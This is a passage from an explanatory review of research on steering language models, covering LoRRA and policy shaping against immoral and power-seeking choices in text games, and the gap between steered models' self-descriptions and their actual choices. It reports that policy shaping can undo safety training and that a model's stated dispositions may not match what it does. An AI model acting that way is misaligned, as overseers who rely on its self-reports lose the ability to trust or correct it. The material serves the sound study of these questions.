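Zou and colleagues describe the pattern as clear, but their table has no error bars. Their size can be roughly estimated from later tests by Mujtaba and colleagues on ten of the same games. In those tests, an agent that scored close to the random level had scores for single types of harm that varied between games with standard deviations of 8 to 22. If the standard deviation is 15, an average over 30 games has a standard error of 15/√30 = 2.7, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 3.9. The 7B model's drop of 6.7 in immorality is then 1.7 standard errors,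 and the 13B model's drop of 4.2 is 1.1. Comparing the models game by game would be more precise, because much of the variation is between games. The drops may well be real, but the averages alone can't establish that.

The experiment also lacks a random control. For LoRRA, this could be a set of adapters trained towards a random target at the same distance, or on an unrelated contrast such as a cheerful and a gloomy character. Steering in the opposite direction partly makes up for this in the 7B model, since disturbing the model should not by itself raise immorality in one case and lower it in the other. The two directions differed by 16.5 points on immorality and 8.0 on power. In the 13B model they differed by only 5.2 and 5.6 points, and nearly all of that came from one set of adapters, which may just have disturbed the model more.

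Each model was tested at only one steering strength in each direction, so the results can't show how the effect changes with α. Doubling α might double the improvement or make the model incoherent. Run length could also affect the scores, because immorality and power are totals over scenes. Mujtaba and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes looped between scenes, which changed both run length and points. An adapter that shortened runs would lower the totals without making any single choice more moral.

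Zou and colleagues scored the modified models only on the games and did not question them about morality or power. Their results are therefore some evidence that internal control can change a model's choices, but they don't show whether the models' descriptions of themselves also changed.

### An ethical prompt on the same benchmark

A simple instruction to behave well had about the same effect on immorality when Mujtaba and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B in ten of the 30 test games. Their prompt instructs the model to be altruistic, follow rules against lying, stealing and harming others, and avoid being power-hungry or greedy. It also leaves out the list of target achievements and asks only for the action that best fits this behaviour.

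Violations fell by 6.4%, from 103.6 to 97.0, compared with 6.7% for LoRRA in the 7B chat model. Power fell by only 1.6%, compared with 5.8% for LoRRA, although the prompt mentioned power explicitly. Points fell from 12.8% to 12.4% of those available. This drop was small even though the model's prompt no longer included the achievements, but there was little room for a larger one because random play earned 12.0%.

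The ethical prompt had uneven effects on individual harms. Scores fell from 107 to 90 for intending harm and from 91 to 80 for stealing. Deception stayed at about 108 despite the rule against lying, and spying rose from 105 to 112. Disutility rose from 97.9 to 100.6. When Mujtaba and colleagues had the model reason about each action before choosing, the ethical prompt lowered violations by only 2.8%. They suggest that their reasoning prompt or the model's small size may explain the small reduction.

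Stronger models might respond more to such a prompt. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 for their language-model agents. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) discusses their results and reports that the most moral agent overall was one told both to behave ethically and not to care about achievements. Because this prompt also removes the agent's goal, some of the improvement may come from the agent no longer having a reason to do harm.

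The LoRRA experiment left the goal in the prompt, which makes its result a little more impressive, but the two experiments used different sets of games. Zou and colleagues also did not report results with an ethical prompt for their own models, so it is unclear whether LoRRA does anything that the "power-aversive and moral" prompt used to train it would not do by itself.

### Test-time policy shaping

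In November 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues published a method that changes an agent's choices from outside. They applied it to their points-seeking agent, which is not a chat model but a set of small networks that estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, after 50,000 steps of training on each game. The method, test-time policy shaping, mixes this agent's action probabilities with those of an ethical classifier:

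P(action) = (1 − w) × P_game(action) + w × P_ethics(action)

The weight w ranges from 0, where the trained agent alone determines the choice, to 1, where the classifier alone does. Mujtaba and colleagues obtained P_ethics by training a separate text classifier for each type of harm on labelled scenes from other MACHIAVELLI games. At each menu, the classifier scores every action for that harm, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities so that the action with the lowest score becomes the most likely. Reversing the sign of the scores steers the agent toward that harm.

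Suppose the trained agent gives a 70% chance to killing a guard, 20% to bribing him and 10% to leaving, while the classifier for killing gives 5%, 45% and 50%. At w = 0.5, the mixed probabilities are 37.5%, 32.5% and 30%. At w = 0.8, they are 18%, 40% and 42%. Killing becomes much less likely, but the chance of bribery, which MACHIAVELLI counts as manipulation, doubles from the original 20%. Mujtaba and colleagues found similar trade-offs in their experiments, where killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose.

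The classifiers catch most violations but raise many false alarms, because violations are rare. For killing, the reported recall of 94% and F1 score of 0.20 imply a precision of about 11%, so roughly eight in nine of the actions flagged as killing do not involve killing. The agent therefore passes up harmless actions, some of which would have earned points.

At w = 0.5, the average total for violations fell from 162 to 100 and the one for power from 164 to 96. These reductions of 38% and 41% are far larger than anything LoRRA achieved. But points also fell by 47%, from 29.7% of those available to 15.6%. The tests in which Mujtaba and colleagues pushed the same agent towards violations suggest that much of the improvement was a side effect:

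| Weight on the classifier | Violations, pushed away | Violations, pushed towards | Points, pushed away | Points, pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained agent alone) | 162.1 | 162.1 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.4 | 101.8 | 109.3 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

At a weight of 0.2, steering the agent towards violations reduced them almost as much as steering it away. Steering in either direction seems to have disrupted a learned strategy of scoring through harmful acts, and violations fell along with the score. Only the gap in violations between the two directions depends on the direction of steering, and it grows from 1.8 points at a weight of 0.2 to 13.4 at 0.8. The larger gap is close to the 16.5-point gap for LoRRA in the 7B model, although the agents and the number of games differ.

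The totals understate how well policy shaping controls a particular harm, because each agent in these averages targeted only one type. At a weight (w) of 0.8, the score for killing was 74 when the agent was steered away from killing and 144 when it was steered toward it, and the corresponding scores for deception were 71 and 159. Mujtaba and colleagues tested the reductions at w = 0.5 and w = 1 against the trained agent. Across the ten games, most were statistically significant, but those for money, stealing, spying and trespassing were not. Their figures for physical harm at w = 1 are inconsistent, with 62 in one table and 91 in another.

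They also tested an agent that Pan and colleagues had designed, which receives a penalty for harmful actions during training. It kept most of its skill:

| Intervention | Agent | Games | Violations | Power | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRRA, away from the traits | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 30 | 100.2 → 93.5 | 106.2 → 100.0 | 19.5 → 19.4 |
| LoRRA, away from the traits | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 30 | 96.6 → 92.4 | 105.4 → 99.9 | 17.7 → 18.8 |
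| Ethical prompt | Llama 2 7B | 10 | 103.6 → 97.0 | 101.0 → 99.4 | 12.8 → 12.4 |
| Policy shaping, w = 0.5 | Agent trained on each game | 10 | 162.1 → 100.1 | 163.7 → 96.4 | 29.7 → 15.6 |
| Penalty during training | Agent trained on each game | 10 | 162.1 → 105.7 | 163.7 → 106.3 | 29.7 → 27.7 |

Much of the difference in size arises because the trained agents start far above the random level, while the language models start close to it. Even the agent with access to the true labels averaged 82 for violations, so a fall from 100 to 93.5 covers more than a third of the distance to that agent's score.

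Policy shaping needs a menu of actions and thousands of labelled scenes, but it doesn't need access to the agent's activations. The training penalty needs a new training run for every game. LoRRA needs access to the weights and two contrasting prompts, but one set of adapters served all 30 games. Policy shaping can also undo earlier safety training. When Mujtaba and colleagues used it against the agents trained with a penalty, again at a weight of 0.8, the agents' killing score rose from 102 to 163.

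### Related work since 2023

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published follow-up that steers morality or power-seeking by changing a model's activations in MACHIAVELLI or a similar text adventure. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, with a plain steering vector, or with the two traits steered separately.

The closest studies each cover only part of steering morality and power-seeking in text games. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) has agents play Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventures with typed commands, but it guides their choices with a personality classifier instead of changing their activations. In 10 of the games, agents of every personality type scored no points in over 90% of attempts, so a test of steering with such weak players could hardly have detected a loss of reward in those games.

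Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, changed models' moral behaviour in both directions by editing their weights or adding text to their prompts. They also used material from Jiminy Cricket, but as 200 separate test items. Because each item covers a single scene, the test doesn't measure how a model handles the consequences of its choices, or whether it would give up points earned over many moves.

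*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses steering vectors for power-seeking, but it scores written answers rather than actions in a game. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 10 for willingness to gain, keep or expand power, whether or not the motive is altruistic. A model could therefore score high for agreeing to run a food bank. MACHIAVELLI's power score similarly counts nursing a sick neighbour.

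## Comparing questionnaire answers with choices under the same steering

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether steering changes both how a model describes itself and what it chooses, though they studied risk-taking rather than morality or power-seeking. They added the same directions, at matched strengths, to four language models while the models answered questionnaires and while they made choices in two gambling games. Directions that made the models describe themselves as risk-takers barely changed their choices. Their choices changed most under other directions, which hardly affected how they described themselves.

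They picked risk-taking partly because earlier prompt-based studies had often failed to link it to self-description. They also cite a large study that found a similar gap in people. Answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behaviour in risky games was only weakly related to those answers, and even to behaviour in other risky games.

### What each explanation predicts

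Kocielnik and colleagues' three explanations of the gap between a model's self-description and its choices lead to different predictions. If the two depend on separate representations, steering along a direction that changes one should not change the other. If they depend on one representation read out in two ways, steering should change both, though perhaps unequally. If the gap comes from how researchers ask the questions, it should shrink when they steer the model the same way in both settings.

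The last explanation has strong support from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a set of personality and risk measures that large groups of people had already taken, and described each answer as

answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

where k is +1 for a statement worded towards the trait and −1 for one worded against it. Suppose a model has an average level of anxiety (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and a bias of +1 towards agreeing. It will answer 4 both to "I worry about things" and to "I keep my cool". On a questionnaire with only the first kind of statement, it would look anxious.

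People who agreed with the worried statements tended to disagree with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82), while models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other (+0.68). Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models on the five main personality traits to this bias toward agreeing regardless of content, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. If a questionnaire score mostly measures this bias, there is little reason to expect it to predict a bet.

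### Two games and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all small chat models with public weights. In the Columbia Card Task, the prompt describes a game with 32 face-down cards and gives the number of loss cards, the amount each gain card adds and the amount a loss card subtracts. The model then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model states in advance how many times it would pump.

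The first questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be lazy", none of them about risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined the five trait scores into the profile earlier research had found in human risk-takers, who score high on openness and extraversion and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The second was DOSPERT, in which respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, from betting a day's income on a horse race to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Six of its items are about ethics, including keeping a wallet that contains $200, and these are the experiment's closest measure of morality.

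Instead of letting the models write out answers, the researchers read the probability of every permitted answer at the point where the model would give it. They then compared the two ends of the scale, which for the card game means

risk score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

If the chance of turning over more than half the deck rises from 50% to 60%, this score rises from 0 to 0.41. The method worked less well for the balloon game. The models rarely answered with a bare number there, so the scores are based on about 4% of the total probability.

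### Nine ways to build a direction for risk

All the directions were supposed to capture risk-taking, but they came from four kinds of material:

| Family | Methods | Source of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or stated intentions for a particular game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and their cautious opposites |
| Own choices | 2 | Game boards on which the model itself leans towards a high or a low number |
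| Risk dispositions | 3 | Descriptions of a daring person and a cautious one, with no mention of either game |
| Big-Five profiles | 2 | Descriptions of an outgoing, careless, disagreeable person and of the reverse, with no mention of risk |

The own-choice directions are built without descriptive text. For one, the researchers showed the model 32 card boards, ranked the boards by the model's expected number of cards turned over, and subtracted its average activation on the lower half from its average on the upper half. For the other, they used 60 boards and a classifier. They also built both kinds from the balloon game, and did the same for the task instructions.

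The researchers injected each vector at every token and at every second layer in the middle of the network, for example from layer 8 to layer 22 of Llama's 32. They repeated each test with 20 variations in the role prompts, layer ranges and ways of building the vector, so that no result would depend on one arbitrary choice.

Some models were much easier to steer than others. In the card game, the effects of steering varied ten times as widely in Qwen as in Ministral. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore divided every effect by the standard deviation of the effects that random vectors had on the same model and measure. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. For example, if the random vectors' effects on a score average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, a real direction has to shift the score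 by more than 0.35. The 3.5 threshold is the 99% cut-off of a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, since there were eight random vectors.

### Trait descriptions moved answers and past choices moved choices

The table gives median effects in control standard deviations at a dose of 1. A case is one method applied to one model in one game.

| Family | Cases where choices passed the threshold | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
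|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big-Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Descriptions of daring people and personality profiles that leave out risk moved questionnaire answers past the threshold in 31 of 40 attempts, but moved choices past it in none of 40. The pattern held for both families of trait descriptions.

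Some of the movement on the questionnaires may come from the agreeing habit that Meyer and colleagues describe. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so a model that became more inclined to agree with everything would score higher on all of it. The Big Five Inventory has reversed items, but too few to cancel the effect completely. If agreement rose by one unit on every statement, openness would rise by 0.6, extraversion and neuroticism by 0.25, and agreeableness and conscientiousness by 0.11, so the combined risk score would still rise by about 0.4. One of the risk-disposition vectors raised all five traits, and openness the most, as general agreement would. The risk profile calls for three of those traits to fall.

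The own-choice directions had by far the largest effects on choices, but mostly in the game they were built from. A vector built from the card game shifted the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by only 0.12. For a model otherwise evenly split, a shift of 0.85 raises the chance of turning over more than half the deck from about 40% at the negative dose to about 60% at the positive one. Across both methods, both games and all four models, the effect of own-choice directions in the other game was 7% of their effect in the original game.

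That makes it doubtful that these directions represent a willingness to take risks. A model presumably tends to turn over more cards when the board has few loss cards or generous gains. Subtracting unfavourable boards from favourable ones could then give a direction for "this board is good", which would make the model turn over more cards without making it more willing to take risks. Such a direction would have little effect in a balloon game and none on questionnaire answers, which matches the results. Comparing cases where the model chose differently on boards with identical odds would help settle this.

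Steering still affected questionnaire answers and choices differently at larger doses. Kocielnik and colleagues tried seven doses from 0.5 to 8, each with its own random control, because random vectors also disturb a model more at higher doses. The trait descriptions' average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control standard deviations, while their effect on questionnaires ranged from 4.6 to 10.6. The own-choice directions' effect on choices rose from 37 to 108 at a dose of 3, then fell to 82 at a dose of 8 as the models' answers reached the limits of the games. Their effect on questionnaires never passed the threshold. At doses of 2 and above, a few trait descriptions moved individual models' choices, but inconsistently. For example, three meant to make models bolder made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

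### How much of a task instruction is wording

The task instructions moved both choices and answers, but they may not be a true exception, because an instruction to flip as many cards as possible both encourages risk-taking and asks for a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions to isolate such surface features. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Another contrasted instructions to give large or small numbers in reply to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. The rest covered game vocabulary, bare numerals, the format of rating scales, and agreement with questionnaire items.

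The direction for turning over many cards contains no mention of risk, but it moved the card score by 2.9, more than the 1.9 from the command to take maximum risks. Subtracting all twelve surface directions from the task-instruction vectors left only 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%). Other ways of averaging gave 14% to 17%. The remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any dose. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions, and removing the one for rating-scale format did not reduce the effect. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect after the same subtraction.

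Whether quantity counts as a shortcut here is debatable, because in both games the larger number is the riskier choice. Subtracting "more cards" from a vector meant to make a model turn over more cards removes some of the behaviour itself, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may be part of the intended policy. Still, a push towards large numbers would also make a model print more copies, which few people would consider risk-seeking. A game in which the smaller number is the riskier choice would show whether the instructions convey anything besides quantity.

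The task instructions and both families of trait descriptions kept 64% to 66% of their questionnaire effects after the same subtraction. So agreement and rating format explain part of the change in questionnaire answers, but probably not most of it.

### Comparing the directions themselves

Comparing the steering vectors' directions is another way to test whether answers and choices depend on the same thing. Vectors that changed the same output were much better aligned than vectors that changed different outputs, with an average absolute cosine similarity 0.41 higher. The researchers compared vectors layer by layer because the direction for a given trait changes through the network and bears little resemblance to the direction for that trait eight layers later. Their significance test adds almost no evidence. There are only 21 ways to split the seven relevant vectors into a group of two and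 a group of five, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is the value the test gave for all four models.

A low cosine does not prove that two directions work independently. Subtracting the surface features removed about 5% of a task-instruction vector's length but 59% of its effect. A firmer test is to subtract from one vector whatever it shares with another group of vectors, then inject the remainder. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed everything shared with the directions that change questionnaire answers, the own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on choices and the task-instruction vectors kept 97%, so the overlap accounted for little of their effect.

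The directions that moved questionnaire answers overlapped. Risk dispositions kept an average of 72% of their effect when the researchers removed one other family, but only 7% when they removed all the others together. For Big-Five profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%. Several kinds of description seem to affect the answers through shared components, which makes it less impressive that so many of them worked.

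The researchers also removed directions from the model's own activations, at every layer and token, while it computed an answer. This reduced the vectors' effects far more. With the other families removed this way, own-choice vectors kept 40% of their effect on choices, and the two kinds of trait description kept 38% and 32% of their effect on answers. On its own, this result suggests that choices and answers depend on shared content.

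The researchers removed the twelve surface directions from the activations during the questionnaires. Steering then stopped working for nearly every vector, whereas removing twelve random directions left it intact. But the same result would follow if the removal had broken something the model needs to give any numerical answer. The surface directions include the one for rating-scale format and several for agreeing with items, and removing them also changed the unsteered answers. The steering vector may still have been pushing the model towards risk, even if the model could no longer express this as a number on the scale. Removing directions during computation therefore shows that an effect passes through some part of the model, but not that this part has anything to do with risk.

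### Which explanation fits best

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in the model's internal representations and not only in the prompts. The shared intervention is evidence against the idea that the gap is just an effect of how researchers ask, since the same steering at the same strength did not close it. But it doesn't rule that idea out, because a vector may work best in the kind of context it came from. The trait-description vectors came from activations on neutral text or on the model's own replies, while the own-choice vectors came from the exact point in a game where the model decides.

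The researchers reply that the task-instruction vectors also came from the decision point and lost most of their effect on choices without the surface cues. This shows that the right context isn't enough on its own, though it may still matter. The natural comparison would be a trait description recorded at the game's decision point.

Separate representations are also hard to tell apart from one representation with several parts. Suppose a model represents risk with two numbers, and its questionnaire answers depend on the first while its choices in the game depend on the second. Whether this counts as two representations or one used in two ways is largely a matter of definition, and every result above fits both descriptions. Either way, a change in what a steered model said about its risk-taking was not a reliable sign of a change in what it did. Steering could even make a model report more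 caution while taking more risk.

### The same gap under prompting

Studies that use only prompts had already found that models' self-descriptions predict their choices poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score (coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on whether it deferred to a user's opinion (0.03).

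A weakness of that study is that broad personality traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues instead asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to flip cards carefully in a given card game. Broad traits did not predict the models' behaviour. But when the questions about intentions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, close to what studies of people find.

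Much of this agreement vanished when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (whether confidence stays consistent on review) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking (card game) | 0.22 | 0.12 |

For sycophancy, the models seem to have acted on questionnaire answers that were still in their context. Asking a model to evaluate a policy makes it more likely to adopt that policy, so a questionnaire placed just before a test can create the consistency it is meant to measure. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive link between answers and behavior when the questionnaire and test were in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more stable but didn't restore the link for any of the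 others.

The steering experiment kept questionnaires and games apart for this reason, and the two studies agree on the main pattern, that material about a specific task affects behaviour more than descriptions of character do. Kocielnik and colleagues also tested the connection directly by giving the models the text behind five of their nine methods as a system prompt. At a dose of 1, the prompts typically had about 11 times the effect of the vectors. Relative to questionnaire answers, choices changed somewhat more under the prompts than under the vectors, but trait descriptions still changed answers much more than choices in the games. Weak steering is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the trait-description vectors failed to change choices.

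The honesty result is a reason not to assume that every trait behaves like risk-taking. But it covers only how a model handles its own confidence, not whether the model lies when lying would benefit it.

There is less evidence about moral and other values, but it supports the same conclusion. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions that should follow from them, and found substantial gaps that varied with the value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which covers 4,941 scenarios, reports that the dialogue a model writes still diverges from its stated values when it reasons explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

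The gap doesn't seem to come from using questionnaires written for people, either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test with 300 new statements about things language models do, such as refusing too often or elaborating without being asked. The models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour on only one factor, verbosity.

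### What a test on morality would need

The risk-taking study covers one trait in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, whose developers don't give outsiders access to activations. Its behavioural measure is a single number, how many cards the model says in advance it would turn over. The models didn't reason before answering, saw no results, and faced no consequences from losing. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that many behavioural tests of language models are still close to questionnaires, and this criticism also applies to the card measure. In an agent playing a whole game, small steering effects might build up over many moves, or large ones might fade.

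The result also fits poorly with the text-game experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which adapters derived from descriptions of a moral or an immoral character still shifted violation scores by several percent in most cases. Their prompts told the model that it was playing that character in a game, which makes them partly task instructions, and adapters are not fixed vectors. The shifts were also small enough that chance could explain some of them. But it is too early to conclude that descriptions of character can never affect moral choices.

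A morality version of the experiment could use menus from MACHIAVELLI. Researchers would build one direction from descriptions of moral and immoral people, another from instructions about how to play, and a third from scenes where the model leans towards or away from a violation. For the third, they would have to match the scenes for points and danger, or the direction might only represent that stealing is safe in a given scene. They would also need to shuffle the option numbers and build controls for violent vocabulary, refusal, and inaction. Inaction could confound the results, as large numbers did in the card game, because leaving the room is often the harmless choice and a vector that makes an agent do less would therefore look like a moral one.

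Half the questionnaire statements should be worded against the trait, and some should name acts that can occur in the game, such as keeping a found purse. The questionnaire and the game should run in separate conversations at the same doses. A direction for honesty or kindness, built the same way as the one for morality, would show whether the agent's choices respond to morality in particular or to any instruction to be good. Random vectors alone would not be a sufficient control, because Xu and Sun's vectors for two opposed ethical theories had almost the same effect.

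## What steered models say and what they give in economic games

In the risk-taking experiment, directions built from descriptions of character changed questionnaire answers but hardly changed bets. Results from economic games are more mixed. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B while it decided how much money to share with another player. A direction for altruism made the model give away more and explain its choices more kindly. A direction for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving, but in several games it acted less forgivingly.

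### Directions for altruism and forgiveness

Sun and Zhang began with a one-sentence description of altruism as benefiting others, often to one's own disadvantage, without expecting anything back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity, helping coworkers and volunteering. Qwen answered each dilemma under ten different prefixes, which are instructions placed before the question. Five were instructions to favour self-sacrifice and five to favour self-interest, giving 500 combinations of prefix and dilemma.

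A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens of each answer, then took the difference between the means for the two kinds of answer. For forgiveness, they repeated the procedure with prefixes that favoured either second chances or accountability.

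They added each direction at layer 20 of 28. A dose of 1 adds the whole average difference between the two kinds of answer, so a dose of 3 moves the activations three times as far as switching prefixes does on average. They tried doses from −5 to 5 but concentrated on −3 to 3, because stronger steering made the answers less coherent. The altruism direction went into six games:

| Game | What the steered model decides |
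|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to a player who has no say |
| Ultimatum | How much of $100 to offer a player who can reject the split, leaving both with nothing |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives three times that amount and may return some of it |
| Apology | How much, up to $100, to pay a player whom it has caused to lose $100 |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if the two players together take more than 100 |
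| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect, when mutual cooperation pays moderately and mutual defection pays nothing |

In each game the model gave a decision and a short justification. Sun and Zhang measured each response in three ways. GPT-4.1-mini rated the whole response for the trait from 0 to 100, and it also extracted the choice, which was a dollar amount or a move. The third measure, the projection, was how far the response's average activation at layer 20 lay along the direction. Adding a direction at layer 20 raises the projection there by construction, so the projection is mainly useful for studying prompts.

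### More money and kinder explanations

At a dose of 3, the altruism direction raised average giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55, more than half of the model's money. Offers in the ultimatum and apology games rose too, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

The justifications changed in the same direction. In the dictator game, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 at a dose of 3. "Utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a dose of −3, 0.2 without steering and 0.02 at a dose of 3. A model steered towards altruism wrote about making a difference to the other player, while one steered away from it wrote about maximising its own payoff.

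Several differences from the risk-taking experiment could explain why a direction built from general advice moved choices here. The dilemmas concerned giving up money or time for other people, which is close to the choice in the dictator game. A description of a daring person is less closely related to deciding how many cards to turn over. Qwen also wrote a justification under steering, and any kind words before the amount could have influenced how much it gave. In the card game, the researchers read the answer's probabilities directly, with no written reasoning before it.

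Sun and Zhang report no random-vector control, though. A model disrupted by steering would also give far more than $15 if it fell back on an even split. The change in vocabulary makes it unlikely that disruption explains the whole effect, but without a control we can't tell how much of the extra $40 is due to altruism.

### Sounding more forgiving while trusting less

In the apology game, the altruism rating tripled between doses of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. Sun and Zhang take this to mean that steering changed the model's persuasive language more than its behaviour. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could pay at most $100, so an offer that starts above $33 can't triple. The description of altruism also mentions motive, so a judge could reasonably rate the same payment higher when the model makes it out of kindness.

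The forgiveness results are harder to explain away because the ratings and the choices moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang tested the forgiveness direction in eight short scenarios. Positive doses raised the forgiveness rating in every game, but choices became less forgiving as the dose rose in the trust game, a costly punishment game and a game about choosing a partner.

In the trust scenarios, the other player has previously kept everything, and in one version has apologised. The model must decide how much of $100 to risk on this player again. At high doses, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and favoured sending about $30 as a measured sign of trust. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and to mention what it might gain. Suppose the unsteered model sends $60, an invented figure:

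| | Without steering | Steered towards forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The other player may have had problems, and the investment could pay off | A small step can begin to rebuild confidence |
| Amount sent | $60 | $30 |
| Amount the other player receives | $180 | $90 |
| Model's final sum if half comes back | $130 | $115 |
| Model's final sum if nothing comes back | $40 | $70 |

The steered explanation is rated higher because it contains more language about forgiveness. But the model has halved the amount it entrusts to the other player, which protects it against a second betrayal.

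This caution may come from the source texts. Sun and Zhang's description of forgiveness includes being willing to "restore trust after it has been broken", and ordinary advice about restoring trust often recommends small steps. The direction may encode that advice along with the willingness to forgive, although nobody has tested this. Caution doesn't explain the results of the costly punishment game as easily, because there the model can pay $5 to take $15 from a player who took more than a fair share, and paying doesn't protect it from anything.

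What counts as a forgiving choice is also debatable. One reason the unsteered model gave for its larger transfer was the hope of profit, which has little to do with forgiveness. In the partner game, one candidate had returned a fair share in 8 of 10 earlier games and the other in 2 of 10, so preferring the first is sensible and doesn't indicate a grudge. The dictator game avoids most of these difficulties because the amount given doesn't depend on what the model expects the other player to do.

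Steering can change those expectations as well. Sun and Zhang built separate directions for expecting other people to be altruistic or forgiving, and rewrote the games so that the model predicted the other player's move. These directions shifted the predictions more, and more consistently as intended, than the directions for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. A change in how much the model sends in a trust game could therefore come from a change in its generosity or in how much it predicts the other player will return.

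### Why negative doses did not produce selfishness

Subtracting the altruism direction made the model slightly more selfish at doses down to −2. At more negative doses, its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. A model that gives $15 can lower its offer by at most $15, which could explain a weak effect but not why the offers rose.

The self-interest prefixes recommend ordinary prudence, such as protecting one's time and helping when there is something to gain. When Sun and Zhang put these prefixes in front of the games, the ratings and projections were about the same as with no prefix. The altruism direction therefore seems to run from the model's normal behaviour to altruism, and the source texts contain little that is more selfish than that normal behaviour.

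Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Suppose, for example, that one number in an activation tracks concern for others and another tracks greed. Normal answers are at (0, 0), altruistic ones at (2, 0) and greedy ones at (0, 2). The direction from normal to altruistic answers is (2, 0). Subtracting it from a normal activation gives (−2, 0), which is no greedier than before and may be a state that later layers rarely receive.

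Another experiment shows that this isn't true of every altruism direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game under prompts that differed in one word. It gave away 49.1% of its money when described as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% when described as a "selfish" one and 46.4% with neither word. The researchers then analysed the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

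Zhang and colleagues kept features that consistently separated the two prompts across nine differently worded pairs. They combined 655 of these features into a steering direction for each layer except the first and last, and added it under a neutral prompt. Positive doses moved giving towards an equal split, and negative doses towards zero. In the trust game, which they had not used to build the direction, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a dose of 1 and 2.8% at a dose of −1.

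Their prompt named selfishness outright and produced behaviour far from the model's default, so the direction had a real selfish end. Whether a trait and its opposite behave as opposite ends of one direction therefore depends partly on the texts used to define the two ends and on the model's default behaviour. Experimenters should report results for positive and negative doses separately, because the difference between them, which the risk-taking study used as its effect size, would hide a one-sided effect.

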